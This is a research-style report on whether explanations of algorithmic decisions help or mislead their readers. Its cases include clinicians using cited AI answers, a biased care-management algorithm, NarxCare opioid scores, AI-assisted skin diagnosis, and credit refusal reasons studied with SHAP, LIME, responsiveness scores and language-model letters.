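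Relying on citations was sensible overall. Where a passage seemed to support CORA, physicians gained 93 right answers and lost 15. CORA answered 92.9% of questions correctly when most of the physicians who rated them saw support, and 65.8% when they didn't. But apparent support also made CORA's mistakes harder to catch. A passage could concern the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question. The physicians didn't see the sources' titles, so the prestige of a famous textbook can't explain their trust.

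The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The difference between 35% and 92% is too large to put down to chance, but it doesn't prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds, because Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians who already found CORA's answer plausible may have read the passages more generously, and some wrong answers may have been more convincing than others. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without help, so part of the overall gain may come from taking a second look.

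Better models make fewer mistakes. A version of CORA that used GPT-5 was right 93.0% of the time on a larger set of the same kind of question. Higher accuracy would reduce the number of misleading citations, but it wouldn't necessarily help a physician recognise the ones that remain.

### The same advice for two different patients

Chanda and colleagues used written questions and didn't compare groups of patients, so their study measured over-reliance but didn't show whether it would harm some groups more than others. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*. They showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with chest pain. The patients all followed the same script, but half the physicians saw a white man and half a Black woman.

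The physicians answered four questions about the patient's care and could revise each answer after getting advice from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. They read a prepared response for two of the questions and could ask the model whatever they liked for the other two.

| Patient | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

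Both groups improved by about 18 points, so the advice did not change the gap between them. Physicians in this study were more accurate about the Black woman, which was unexpected because an earlier study with the same videos had found bias in physicians' answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching.

This result is encouraging, but it covers only one case, with 25 physicians in each group, and could easily have missed a moderate difference. Race and sex also changed together, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. More importantly, the advice wasn't biased. When Goh and colleagues queried GPT-4 repeatedly, with and without the patient's demographics, its suggestions stayed much the same. The study therefore shows that physicians accepted the same useful advice about equally for two patients. Unlike Jabbour's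 trial, which included advice that was worse for older and heavier patients, it didn't test whether physicians would resist biased advice.

The study also does not isolate the effect of explanations, since nobody received the recommendations without the accompanying text. In a survey afterwards, physicians asked for chatbots that support their recommendations with citations. CORA provides such citations, and its results suggest that they would help on average but make some errors more convincing.

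### True reasons for the wrong prediction

A faithful list of reasons would probably have hidden the best-documented case of unequal treatment by a medical algorithm in use. US hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated health problems extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so many hospitals and insurers use commercial software to decide who needs them most. By industry estimates at the time of Obermeyer and colleagues' study, such software covered about 200 million people in the United States each year.

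Obermeyer and colleagues obtained scores from one widely used algorithm for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

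This happened because the algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the hospital used this prediction as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients in the study had 58% more chronic conditions than white patients on average (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540 a year). Because of unequal access to care, the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

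If the software had given reasons for its scores, one reason for a Black patient's low score might have been "few outpatient visits last year". This could be entirely faithful to the model, because someone who rarely sees a doctor usually costs less. It would also sound like good news about the patient's health, but Black patients at this hospital made fewer outpatient visits than white patients and went to the emergency department almost twice as often, a pattern that may reflect worse access to ordinary care.

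Feature attributions would not have exposed the fault, because they describe how the inputs lead to the prediction, and the fault was that the algorithm predicted spending instead of illness. A plain statement that "this score estimates next year's spending" would have been more useful than any list of inputs, but the doctor would still have had to know that spending understates illness more for Black patients than for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues measured the algorithm's unequal effect directly but didn't test any explanations, so these conclusions about explanations are inferences.

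The hospital gave doctors a chance to correct the scores. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their doctors background data and asked whether the programme would help. Yet only 18.2% of the patients in the programme were Black, barely more than the 17.7% that Obermeyer and colleagues report for the algorithm's own selection. The two figures may not cover exactly the same patients, but there is little sign that doctors made up for the bias, even with more information.

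### A painkiller score and two dogs

NarxCare, an algorithmic system that US doctors and pharmacists use when they prescribe or dispense painkillers, seems to have affected care in practice. It gives each patient three scores based on their prescriptions for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, and a fourth for overdose risk. According to Marketplace's *Artificial intelligence may influence whether you can get pain medication* (2023), the overdose score takes account of how many doctors wrote the prescriptions, how many pharmacies filled them and how high the doses were. At the time, NarxCare's developer, Bamboo Health, said that hundreds of health care facilities and five of the six largest pharmacy chains used the system.

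These inputs can have an innocent explanation, since someone who visits several doctors may have several illnesses rather than be collecting opioids. Wired's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) investigated the system, and the journalist who wrote it later described one of the cases in an article held in the AI Incident Database. A woman was in hospital with painful endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it. The hospital stopped her opioids, and her gynaecologist then refused to keep treating her because of her high score. She had no drug problem. Her score was apparently high because prescriptions for her two sick rescue dogs were recorded under her name, which made it look as if she was going from doctor to doctor for drugs.

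"Several prescribers" would have been a faithful explanation of her score, since the data did contain several prescribers, but it would also have seemed to confirm the suspicion. The same journalist heard from a man whose high score led pharmacies to repeatedly reject his prescriptions for addiction treatment, although such medicines reduce the risk of an overdose.

According to *Fighting Addiction or Denying Care?*, NarxCare's developer says the scores should assist a doctor's decision, not replace it. Marketplace also mentions a peer-reviewed study that found the scores could be useful for a first screening of patients. But Drug Policy Facts' *Clinical Decision Support Tools and Pain Management* quotes research that describes NarxCare as having entered clinical care without rigorous external validation or regulatory approval.

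The legal article *Dosing Discrimination* argues that scores like these worsen discrimination by race, sex, income and state of health. People with chronic illnesses would plausibly be at a disadvantage because they need more doctors and prescriptions. But individual stories can't show how often this happens or to whom. They also can't separate the score's influence on care from that of any reasons shown with it, so the effect of those reasons remains unmeasured.

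Doctors and pharmacists are unlikely to notice that a prescription was really for a dog, whereas the owner would probably recognise it at once. But patients may not get the chance to spot such an error. In KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, one woman who believes that the scores harmed her care said nobody had mentioned a Narx Score when doctors denied her an opioid in the past.

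## Can the same explanation help a clinician and mislead a patient?

About a third of adults turn to AI for health information, according to Sayres and Liu's *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (2026), and many of them read its explanations without a clinician to check them. In two experiments on skin disease, written explanations seemed to make laypeople follow an AI more closely whether it was right or wrong, while wrong advice did not measurably reduce physicians' accuracy. However, the physicians had very few correct answers that wrong advice could have changed, so the contrast with laypeople is weaker than it looks.

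### Moles for the public, rashes for physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes both experiments, which took place in 2024. *Nature Medicine* published a later version in August 2026.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They had read a short guide to warning signs such as an uneven border. Each person judged 12 images. Half of the 12 showed melanomas, and half showed dark skin. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two, an accuracy of 83.3%.

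In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, with a list of 445 skin diseases to help them complete the names. This AI was correct about 79% of the time.

One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The other groups also saw a heat map, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images. About half the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it. The rest saw the AI's answer from the start, then reconsidered their own with the AI's hidden.

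GPT-4V received the photograph and a separate AI's diagnosis, with instructions to justify that diagnosis in short bullet points and add nothing else. It had no access to that AI's workings, so its text could match them only by chance. In one case the diagnostic AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", which sounds like a textbook sign of cancer.

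### When does explained advice stop helping?

Laypeople got 69.7% of the images right on their own and 75.8% with the AI. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each kind of assistance. The last column is calculated from the columns for right and wrong advice.

| Assistance | AI right | AI wrong | Overall | AI accuracy at which the benefit disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
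| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 63% |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 62% |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

If the AI is right with probability $p$, the average gain from advice with a written explanation is

$$g(p) = 13.4\,p - 21.1\,(1-p).$$

At the experiment's 83.3% accuracy, the gain is about 7.7 points, compared with 4.7 for the prediction alone. The gain falls to zero when the AI's accuracy is $p = 21.1/34.5$, or about 61%. Below that, people would do better without the AI.

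The prediction alone stops helping when the AI's accuracy falls to 63%, and adding a written explanation does not raise that threshold. The explanation lowers average accuracy, compared with the prediction alone, only when the AI is right less than about 58% of the time, and at that level both kinds of advice do harm. These thresholds assume that people would follow a less accurate AI just as readily, which Xu and colleagues didn't test.

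Although accuracy improved on average, a patient whose mole the AI misjudges is worse off with the more persuasive explanation and has no way of knowing that the AI is wrong. The average also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, although missing a melanoma is far worse than worrying about a harmless mole. Almost all of the improvement came from harmless moles, where the AI raised accuracy by 11.1 points. For melanomas, the gain was 0.5 points and not significant.

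Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation didn't significantly change accuracy when the AI was right or when it was wrong. But the gap between accuracy in those two cases was significantly larger with the explanation, at 34.5 points compared with 23.2, a difference of 11.3 (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6). This is reasonable evidence that the text made people more dependent on the AI, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

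*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also found that people followed correct AI advice more often when it came with an explanation in ordinary language (74.6% vs. 69.9% of the time). It found no measurable loss in their ability to overrule wrong advice, but warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

### Poor explanations and misplaced confidence

Three dermatologists rated how accurate and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, laypeople gained 11 to 12 points more from text than from heat maps, and about 9 points more than from similar images. When the dermatologists rated the explanations highly, the gains did not differ significantly. Poor text therefore seems to persuade people more than poor pictures do.

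Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that laypeople found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. But the tests in the preprint compare text with other formats, so they don't establish that poor text is more persuasive than good text.

Xu and colleagues suggest that text persuades because it takes little effort to use. People have to interpret a heat map or compare similar images, whereas a written explanation links a visible feature directly to a diagnosis. Text may even change what people see. Someone who reads "irregular border" may then see an ambiguous edge as irregular.

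The AI raised laypeople's confidence slightly, by about 2 points, whether they saw a written explanation or only the prediction. But when the AI was wrong, confidence predicted accuracy less well among people who had read the explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the likely result in a clinic, where a doctor has to both diagnose the patient and talk them out of a wrong diagnosis.

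### Physicians had few right answers to lose

The physicians' first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time without AI. AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points overall. The prediction alone raised it by 25.8 points and the written explanation by 17.7, but the difference was not significant. Wrong advice left the physicians' accuracy almost unchanged, whichever explanation came with it.

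Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's mistakes. In Columbia DBMI's article, Xu says that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while for a less experienced person it may become part of the evidence. This is plausible, but the accuracy figures are a weak test of it. About half the physicians answered before seeing the AI, and each saw two or three wrong predictions, for roughly 190 decisions in total. If their unaided accuracy on those images was also 11.5%, the AI could have overturned only about 22 right answers, or five or six for each kind of assistance.

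The accuracy figures would also stay the same if a physician replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, even though that would be over-reliance. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answers would be a better test.

Clinicians who start with more right answers lose some of them. This happened in the trial of biased diagnostic models and when Chanda and colleagues showed physicians citations that seemed to support wrong answers.

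Written explanations did seem to help the primary care physicians judge their own reliability. With them, more confident physicians tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). Specialists may benefit more from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were 82.7% accurate with explained predictions and 79.9% with predictions alone. With the explanations, 34 of them improved and 20 got worse.

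The best comparison of expertise is between the physicians and 320 medical students who did the same task. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. The share was lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

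But whether someone is labelled deferential depends partly on skill. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still have about a three in four chance of missing all of the two or three cases the AI got wrong, and so of being labelled deferential. The students may have deferred more, or they may have known less dermatology.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Showing the AI's answer first might anchor people to it. Among laypeople, the share who were deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when its answer came first. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who saw written explanations. Neither increase was significant after adjustment for other differences between participants, and the order did not significantly affect final accuracy in either experiment.

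The preprint's summary nevertheless says that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. The published abstract, listed in Stanford University's *All Publications*, says only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". That wording fits the evidence better than Columbia DBMI's statement that clinicians became "noticeably more likely to defer".

Asking people to commit to an answer first is still a sensible precaution, because it takes little effort and records what they thought before the AI influenced them. It may be less useful to patients, who often consult an AI because they have no idea what the answer is.

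### Why the gap between skin tones narrowed

Laypeople and physicians were both more accurate on light skin than on dark skin. With AI, the gap fell from 3.3 to 1.7 percentage points among laypeople and from 4.6 to 2.9 among physicians. Xu and colleagues describe these as reductions in disparity, but the change in the gap was not statistically significant in either experiment.

If the gaps did narrow, we can't attribute that to the explanations. Xu and colleagues had trained the AI to perform evenly across skin tones. The mole model's accuracy differed by 2.1 points between light and dark skin, compared with 9.1 points for a model with ordinary training. The reported gaps also combine results from all four kinds of assistance, including one that gave only the AI's prediction, without an explanation.

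An earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues, which Xu and colleagues cite, suggests that the effect depends heavily on the AI. The gap in physicians' performance between skin tones narrowed when they used an AI that was 84% accurate and widened when they used one that was 47% accurate.

Persuasive explanations could make an uneven AI more unequal in its effects. Suppose the AI for moles were right 90% of the time on light skin and 75% of the time on dark skin. If people responded to right and wrong advice as the laypeople did, their accuracy would change by these amounts, in percentage points:

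| Assistance | Light skin | Dark skin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +6.3 | +2.8 | 3.5 |
| With written explanation | +10.0 | +4.8 | 5.2 |

Patients in both groups would be better off with the written explanation, but it would widen the gap between the groups by 1.7 points. This inference from average effects assumes that people respond to the advice the same way for both skin tones.

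### Are the least informed patients most at risk?

Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, told MIT that people with the least medical knowledge are the most likely to be misled when an AI explains a wrong answer. Comparing laypeople with physicians across the two experiments can't establish this, because the laypeople chose between two answers and the physicians among hundreds. The explanations also differed, because the researchers told GPT-4V to write for "a lay person" in one experiment and for "a general medical expert" in the other.

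Among the laypeople, those who counted as deferential had been less accurate before they saw the AI (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the rest). But they gained more from it (9.3 points, compared with 3.8), because following an AI that is usually right is a good strategy for someone who knows little. People with experience of skin disease were more likely to be deferential, so familiarity with the subject didn't seem to protect them from deferring.

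Age may matter too. People aged 55 to 64 were about 60 percentage points more likely to be deferential than those aged 18 to 24, but people aged 65 or over didn't differ significantly from the youngest group. These results concern reliance on the AI in general and don't show that explanations affected one age group more than another. The analyses didn't include education, health literacy or first language.

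Health literacy is a person's ability to find, understand and judge health information. Low health literacy could make someone easier to mislead, but it could also keep them from using AI at all. *Predicting the Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence for Health Information* cites research that links low health literacy to less trust in online health resources, including AI tools. Such patients might be less exposed to an AI's mistakes but also miss out on its help.

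Those who do use AI may find its answers hard to read and may not know which follow-up questions to ask, according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They may also be less inclined to check what it tells them. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a survey of 487 adults by Alhur and Alnasser, in which people with better digital health literacy intended more strongly to verify AI advice. People who found the information mentally taxing were more inclined to follow it unchecked. The survey measured intentions at one point in time, so it can't show what people would do or whether literacy caused the difference.

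A general warning may not close this gap. In an experiment on health information from language models, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that warnings about risk lowered people's trust but did not make them more confident about when to rely on the AI. Participants who knew more about AI did become more confident in their decisions, while those who knew less lost more trust without gaining that confidence. The warning may have left them distrusting good advice as well as bad.

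In a larger study of laypeople and skin disease, Sayres, Liu and colleagues at Google asked 2,345 people to imagine that a patient's skin condition was their own. The study didn't compare right and wrong advice, so it is not a replication. With ordinary search tools, 8% of participants named the condition correctly. With an AI that displayed several possible conditions, textbook images and treatment information, 23% did. Even when dermatologists' diagnoses secretly replaced the AI's, only 36% did.

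Even with a name for the condition, people who used the AI were not significantly better than those who didn't at choosing the right next step, such as a home remedy or an urgent appointment. They were slightly more likely to choose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would (30%, compared with 27%).

A smaller study by Sayres and Liu tested an app of this kind with 110 people who had skin problems of their own, in a community where many rely on California's public health insurance for people on low incomes. The app was available in four languages, speakers of each were there to help, and every participant saw a clinician straight afterwards. The participants became better at naming their condition, though most still couldn't, and the clinicians found the app helpful 92% of the time. Sayres and Liu don't compare the language groups, so a difference between the groups could have gone unnoticed.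 *Health literacy and attitudes toward clinical AI*, a survey in Istanbul, calls for trials that test different formats of explanation on people with different levels of literacy.

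## Can people refused credit use the reasons they are given?

Many people refused credit could not win approval by acting on any single reason in their letter, even if every reason is true. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024) used SHAP and LIME to generate lists of refusal reasons for three lending datasets. On one dataset, 77% of the SHAP lists and 93% of the LIME lists included no single factor the applicant could have changed to win approval.

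### From scores to a short list

US lenders were listing their reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes two methods that official guidance has suggested since 1985. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed, and reports the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for length of employment and 60 for existing debt, and people who only just passed average 50 and 75. The shortfalls are 30 and 15, so the lender lists "length of employment" first.

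A machine-learning model has no table of points, so lenders commonly rank its inputs by their SHAP or LIME scores. Software then takes the top inputs, customarily no more than four, and replaces each with a stock phrase.

A list like this gives the applicant's worst deficiencies, which may be the hardest to repair, whereas a counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have led to approval. A typical stock reason is "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The counterfactual version might be that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more.

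### What the lender assumes about the applicant

Both kinds of explanation present an input to the model as something a person can adjust on its own. Barocas and colleagues give the example of an applicant who could qualify with either $5,000 more income or six more months in their job. If they move to a better-paid job, their income rises but their length of employment drops to zero, and the lender may refuse them again. If they stay and wait for a raise, both figures rise, so they may need less than the extra $5,000. The letter mentions neither complication, and an applicant whose letter lists only income may not know that changing jobs could hurt them.

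The "nearest" way to pass also depends on how the program weighs income against years in a job. It usually bases this on how widely each figure varies in the training data. One lender's data might make a year in a job equal to $5,000 of income and another's $10,000, so the two lenders could give the same person different advice. Neither figure reflects how hard each change would be for that person. Someone with small children may find extra shifts impossible but have no trouble putting fewer purchases on a credit card.

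Advice can also conflict with a person's other needs. Staying in a job to build a longer employment record makes little sense for someone who needs another employer's health insurance. A lender could tailor its advice if it knew about applicants' health, families and plans, but Barocas and colleagues point out that collecting this information would reduce the autonomy that explanations are supposed to restore.

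The advice may also go out of date, because lenders retrain their models. Barocas and colleagues cite a proposal by Wachter and colleagues that lenders should have to treat a counterfactual as a promise and honour it even if the model has since changed. Even then, the lender would choose which counterfactual to offer. An applicant who learns how to qualify for a loan at a high interest rate may not realise that different changes would have earned them a lower one, and the lender profits from the more expensive loan.

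### Reasons without recourse

Cheon and colleagues call inputs "reasons without recourse" when a lender gives them as reasons but changing them would not lead to approval. The applicant may be unable to change the input, as with age, or may be able to change it but never by enough to reach the pass mark.

To find more useful reasons, they calculate a responsiveness score for each input. This is the share of feasible changes to that input alone that would turn the refusal into an approval. If $R_j(x)$ is the set of records that applicant $x$ could reach by changing input $j$, the score is

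$$\mu_j(x) = \frac{1}{|R_j(x)|}\sum_{x' \in R_j(x)} \mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x') = \text{approve}\bigr],$$

where $f$ is the model and $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The set leaves out impossible changes, such as getting younger. It also includes automatic side effects, so a longer account history makes the applicant correspondingly older.

Cheon and colleagues illustrate this with an applicant aged 24 who has three loans and no guarantor.

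| Change | Loans | Guarantor | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | No | Refuse |
| Pay off one loan | 2 | No | Approve |
| Pay off two loans | 1 | No | Refuse |
| Pay off all three loans | 0 | No | Approve |
| Find a guarantor | 3 | Yes | Approve |

Two of the three possible changes to the number of loans work, so loans score 2/3. The only possible change to the guarantor input works, so that input scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it. A letter based on these scores would list the guarantor first, then the loans, and leave out age.

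The score measures how often a change works and does not account for how hard it is to make. Finding a guarantor scores 1 even for an applicant who knows nobody with money. An applicant who read "number of loans" in a letter and paid off two loans would be refused again.

### Three lending datasets

Cheon and colleagues trained several models to predict repayment. They used home-equity credit data from the credit-scoring company FICO, the German loan data, and a large consumer credit dataset from the data competition website Kaggle. They then listed the top four reasons for each refusal. The table gives the results for logistic regression. The first row is the number of people in each dataset, and the other rows are percentages of the people refused.

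| | FICO | German | Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the dataset | 5,842 | 1,000 | 120,268 |
| Could pass by changing one input | 41.0% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| Would have to change two or more | 36.8% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| Could not pass whatever they changed | 22.2% | 7.4% | 15.6% |
| SHAP list had no reason that would help alone | 77.3% | 100.0% | 46.8% |
| LIME list had no reason that would help alone | 92.7% | 91.7% | 65.5% |

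The explanation methods are only partly to blame for these failures. On the FICO data, no single change would have worked for 59% of refused applicants. For the other 41%, SHAP listed at least one helpful reason for a little over half and LIME for fewer than one in five. SHAP is more to blame for the German results, because nearly three-quarters of the people refused could have passed with one change and it didn't list a working change for any of them. Only nine of the 36 inputs in that version of the data were things an applicant could alter.

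Leaving unchangeable inputs out of the lists helped only modestly on the FICO data, raising the share of SHAP lists with a helpful reason from 22.7% to 29.7%. Even if people can change an input in principle, doing so may not get a particular applicant past the pass mark.

The choice of model can matter more than the choice of reasons. With XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, 53.1% of refused FICO applicants had no way to pass, instead of 22.2%. More complicated models aren't always worse for applicants. On the Kaggle data, a random forest, which also combines many trees, left only 0.2% with no way to pass, compared with 15.6% for logistic regression. A lender could check this percentage before choosing a model.

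These are best-case figures, because Cheon and colleagues ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone. They counted a change as available even if a particular applicant could never afford it.

### Approved for earning less

In those experiments, the researchers had simplified the inputs into categories. When they retrained XGBoost on the exact figures in the Kaggle data, they found some stranger cases. One applicant had a monthly income of 4,100. No raise would have led to approval, but a pay cut of 581 or more would have. Barocas and colleagues had used advice to earn less as an example of an absurd explanation, and thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would learn such a pattern. This was a research model, and a bank might well have caught the problem, but the case shows that standard training can produce such a pattern.

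Another applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66%, refused them at 55%, and approved them again below about 50%. "Credit utilisation" would have been a true reason for the refusal, but an applicant who acted on it could have been refused again because they reduced their balance more than necessary.

Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists for this model contained at least one reason that would reliably help applicants who moved far enough in the direction most people would expect. No list consisted entirely of such reasons.

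Letters based on responsiveness scores would avoid most of this, but they could mislead someone refused mainly because of a trait they can't change. That person would see only the things they could change, and might conclude that the refusal was within their control. Barocas and colleagues raise the same objection to counterfactual explanations. The objection is serious because people who suspect discrimination most need to know the true reasons when they can't do anything about them. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the usual explanation from people who have no recourse and alerting the developer or a regulator instead. That would spare applicants false hope, but it could also leave them without the reasons that US law entitles them to. A letter with separate lists of why the lender refused and what would change its decision would explain the refusal and still help applicants who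 can act on it.

### One true reason among several

A language model that faithfully turns the largest attributions into a letter improves the wording but still passes on reasons that applicants can't use to get approved. It can also introduce such reasons itself when it explains a decision made under written rules.

Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family that applies for US public housing. Their net assets are above the $100,000 limit, and they also own a home they could live in. Either fact is enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model from Google, received the rules and the application and explained that the family's assets were too high. It cited the right regulation. But if the family brought their assets under the limit and reapplied, they would be refused again because of the house. (Selling the house might not be enough either,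 since the money from the sale could keep their assets above the limit.)

Arunkumar works out in advance when this will happen. Let $R_1, \dots, R_k$ be the reasons for a refusal, each a smallest set of facts that is sufficient for it, and let $\Delta$ be the facts the explanation cites that the person could change without asking for something different. The explanation offers a way out only if

$$\Delta \cap R_i \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } i,$$

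which means that it has to cite at least one fact from every reason. The family's reasons are {assets} and {home}, which have no fact in common, so neither is enough by itself. If two reasons did share a fact, changing that one could remove both.

The study tested 20 language models on 420 invented cases under seven sets of rules. Three sets covered US food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four controlled access to computer systems. The table shows how often the explanations identified a change that would reverse the refusal, by the number of reasons for refusal.

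| Reasons that applied | 11 small open models | Same models, told to name every rule | 5 frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 84% |

In cases with several reasons, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, recent commercial frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, offered a way to change the decision 99% of the time. Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, did so 23% of the time. When four open models reasoned at length before answering, their rates rose from 40–77% to 89–99%. The gap between the frontier models and Gemma matters because an agency or lender that wants to keep personal data on its own computers may choose a small open model.

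Checking that the stated reasons are true would not catch these failures. Of the explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% would still have left a person who acted on them refused. When Arunkumar asked GPT-6 Luna to judge whether the reasons were correct, it was not much better than chance at spotting the useless explanations. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, it ranked a useful explanation above a useless one 97% of the time.

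Even the good results are somewhat generous, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would work, even one it never suggests. Arunkumar also had 13 of the models address the person directly and tested the changes they proposed exactly as written. The proposed changes worked for only 8 to 56% of explanations, depending on the model. That test did not include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol.

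Most credit models add up many factors instead of applying separate rules, so a large improvement in one factor can make up for a weakness in another. Credit decisions come closest to having this problem when the lender also has fixed cut-offs, for instance on recent bankruptcies. The 37% of refused FICO applicants who would have to change two or more inputs face a similar difficulty, because lenders don't normally tell applicants that they need to act on the reasons in a letter together. Arunkumar's percentages don't estimate how often real claimants get useless letters, because the study drew its cases evenly from possible combinations of facts and had no human readers.

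### What people do with the reasons

Short lists of reasons can work well when every item is something a person can improve. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) asked 100 online participants to act as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Participants read either a ranked list of the three most important skills or a counterfactual giving the exact skill levels that would have succeeded. They then chose courses for the student to take before reapplying.

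Their plans succeeded about equally often, 77.2% of the time with the list and 78.5% with the counterfactual. But the students were short of money and needed to reapply quickly, which the algorithm didn't take into account. When the recommended courses ran late in the year, successful plans took an average of 2.90 semesters with the counterfactual and 2.47 with the list. Most participants followed the counterfactual closely and missed the quicker route. Still, 74% preferred it to the list. In a later experiment, participants given two counterfactuals made successful plans more often than those given the list, but their plans were still slower when the timetable was awkward.

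This is compatible with the results from the lending data. In the internship task, better skills always helped and there were courses for every skill, so participants could usefully act on any of the reasons. Upadhyay and colleagues also gave participants practice rounds, which refused borrowers don't get.

People may use reasons to find mistakes instead. A 2013 federal study, cited in the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), found that 5% of consumers had errors in their credit reports serious enough to make borrowing more expensive. *Credit where credit is due* (2025), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), tested whether consumers could spot when an algorithm's credit decision relied on wrong data about the applicant or on faulty logic. Listing the data the algorithm had used made wrong data harder to spot but helped people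 challenge faulty logic, according to *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by the Australian finance industry body AFIA.

The first of these results is surprising, since someone would need a list of the data to find a wrong entry. Perhaps an error is hard to spot in a long list. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports in *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025) that participants welcomed the extra information and felt more confident about disagreeing with the algorithm. Their confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation helps them find errors.

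More precise explanations can also be harder to read. Legal experts in *The explanation dialogues* examined explanations from LORE, a method that suggests a change in the applicant's circumstances. One expert called them "too difficult for a random bank consumer". The experts also found it unclear what any change other than the one suggested would do. These are experts' opinions about applicants, and the experts disagreed about how easy the explanations were to understand.

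### Who has further to go?

Getting a refusal reversed can be harder for one group than another, even when everyone gets the same kind of letter. Popoola and Sheppard describe a study of credit and reoffending predictions in which some demographic groups had to change more inputs, and by larger amounts, than more privileged groups to get the same result. They attribute the difference to where the model's decision boundary lies and how the groups' circumstances differ, not to intentional discrimination. Even when a model passes a recognised test of fair prediction, people in one group may have to change more than people in another.

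Cheon and colleagues give an invented example of how an accurate model can leave a whole group without recourse. The model has two inputs, whether a person is at least 60 and whether they have savings of at least $60,000. Among younger people with savings, 30 out of 40 repay, so the most accurate model approves them. Among older people with savings, only 10 out of 40 repay, so it refuses them. Giving a 65-year-old "insufficient savings" as the reason would be useless, because the model would refuse them with or without the money.

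The average cost of recourse can hide inequality as well. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) argues that researchers should also count how often each group needs recourse. Suppose two groups each contain 100 people who would repay a loan, and a lender wrongly refuses 10 in the first group and 30 in the second. Each person refused has to pay off $1,000 of debt to be approved. The average cost per refused person is the same in both groups, but the average across all creditworthy people is $100 in the first group and $300 in the second.

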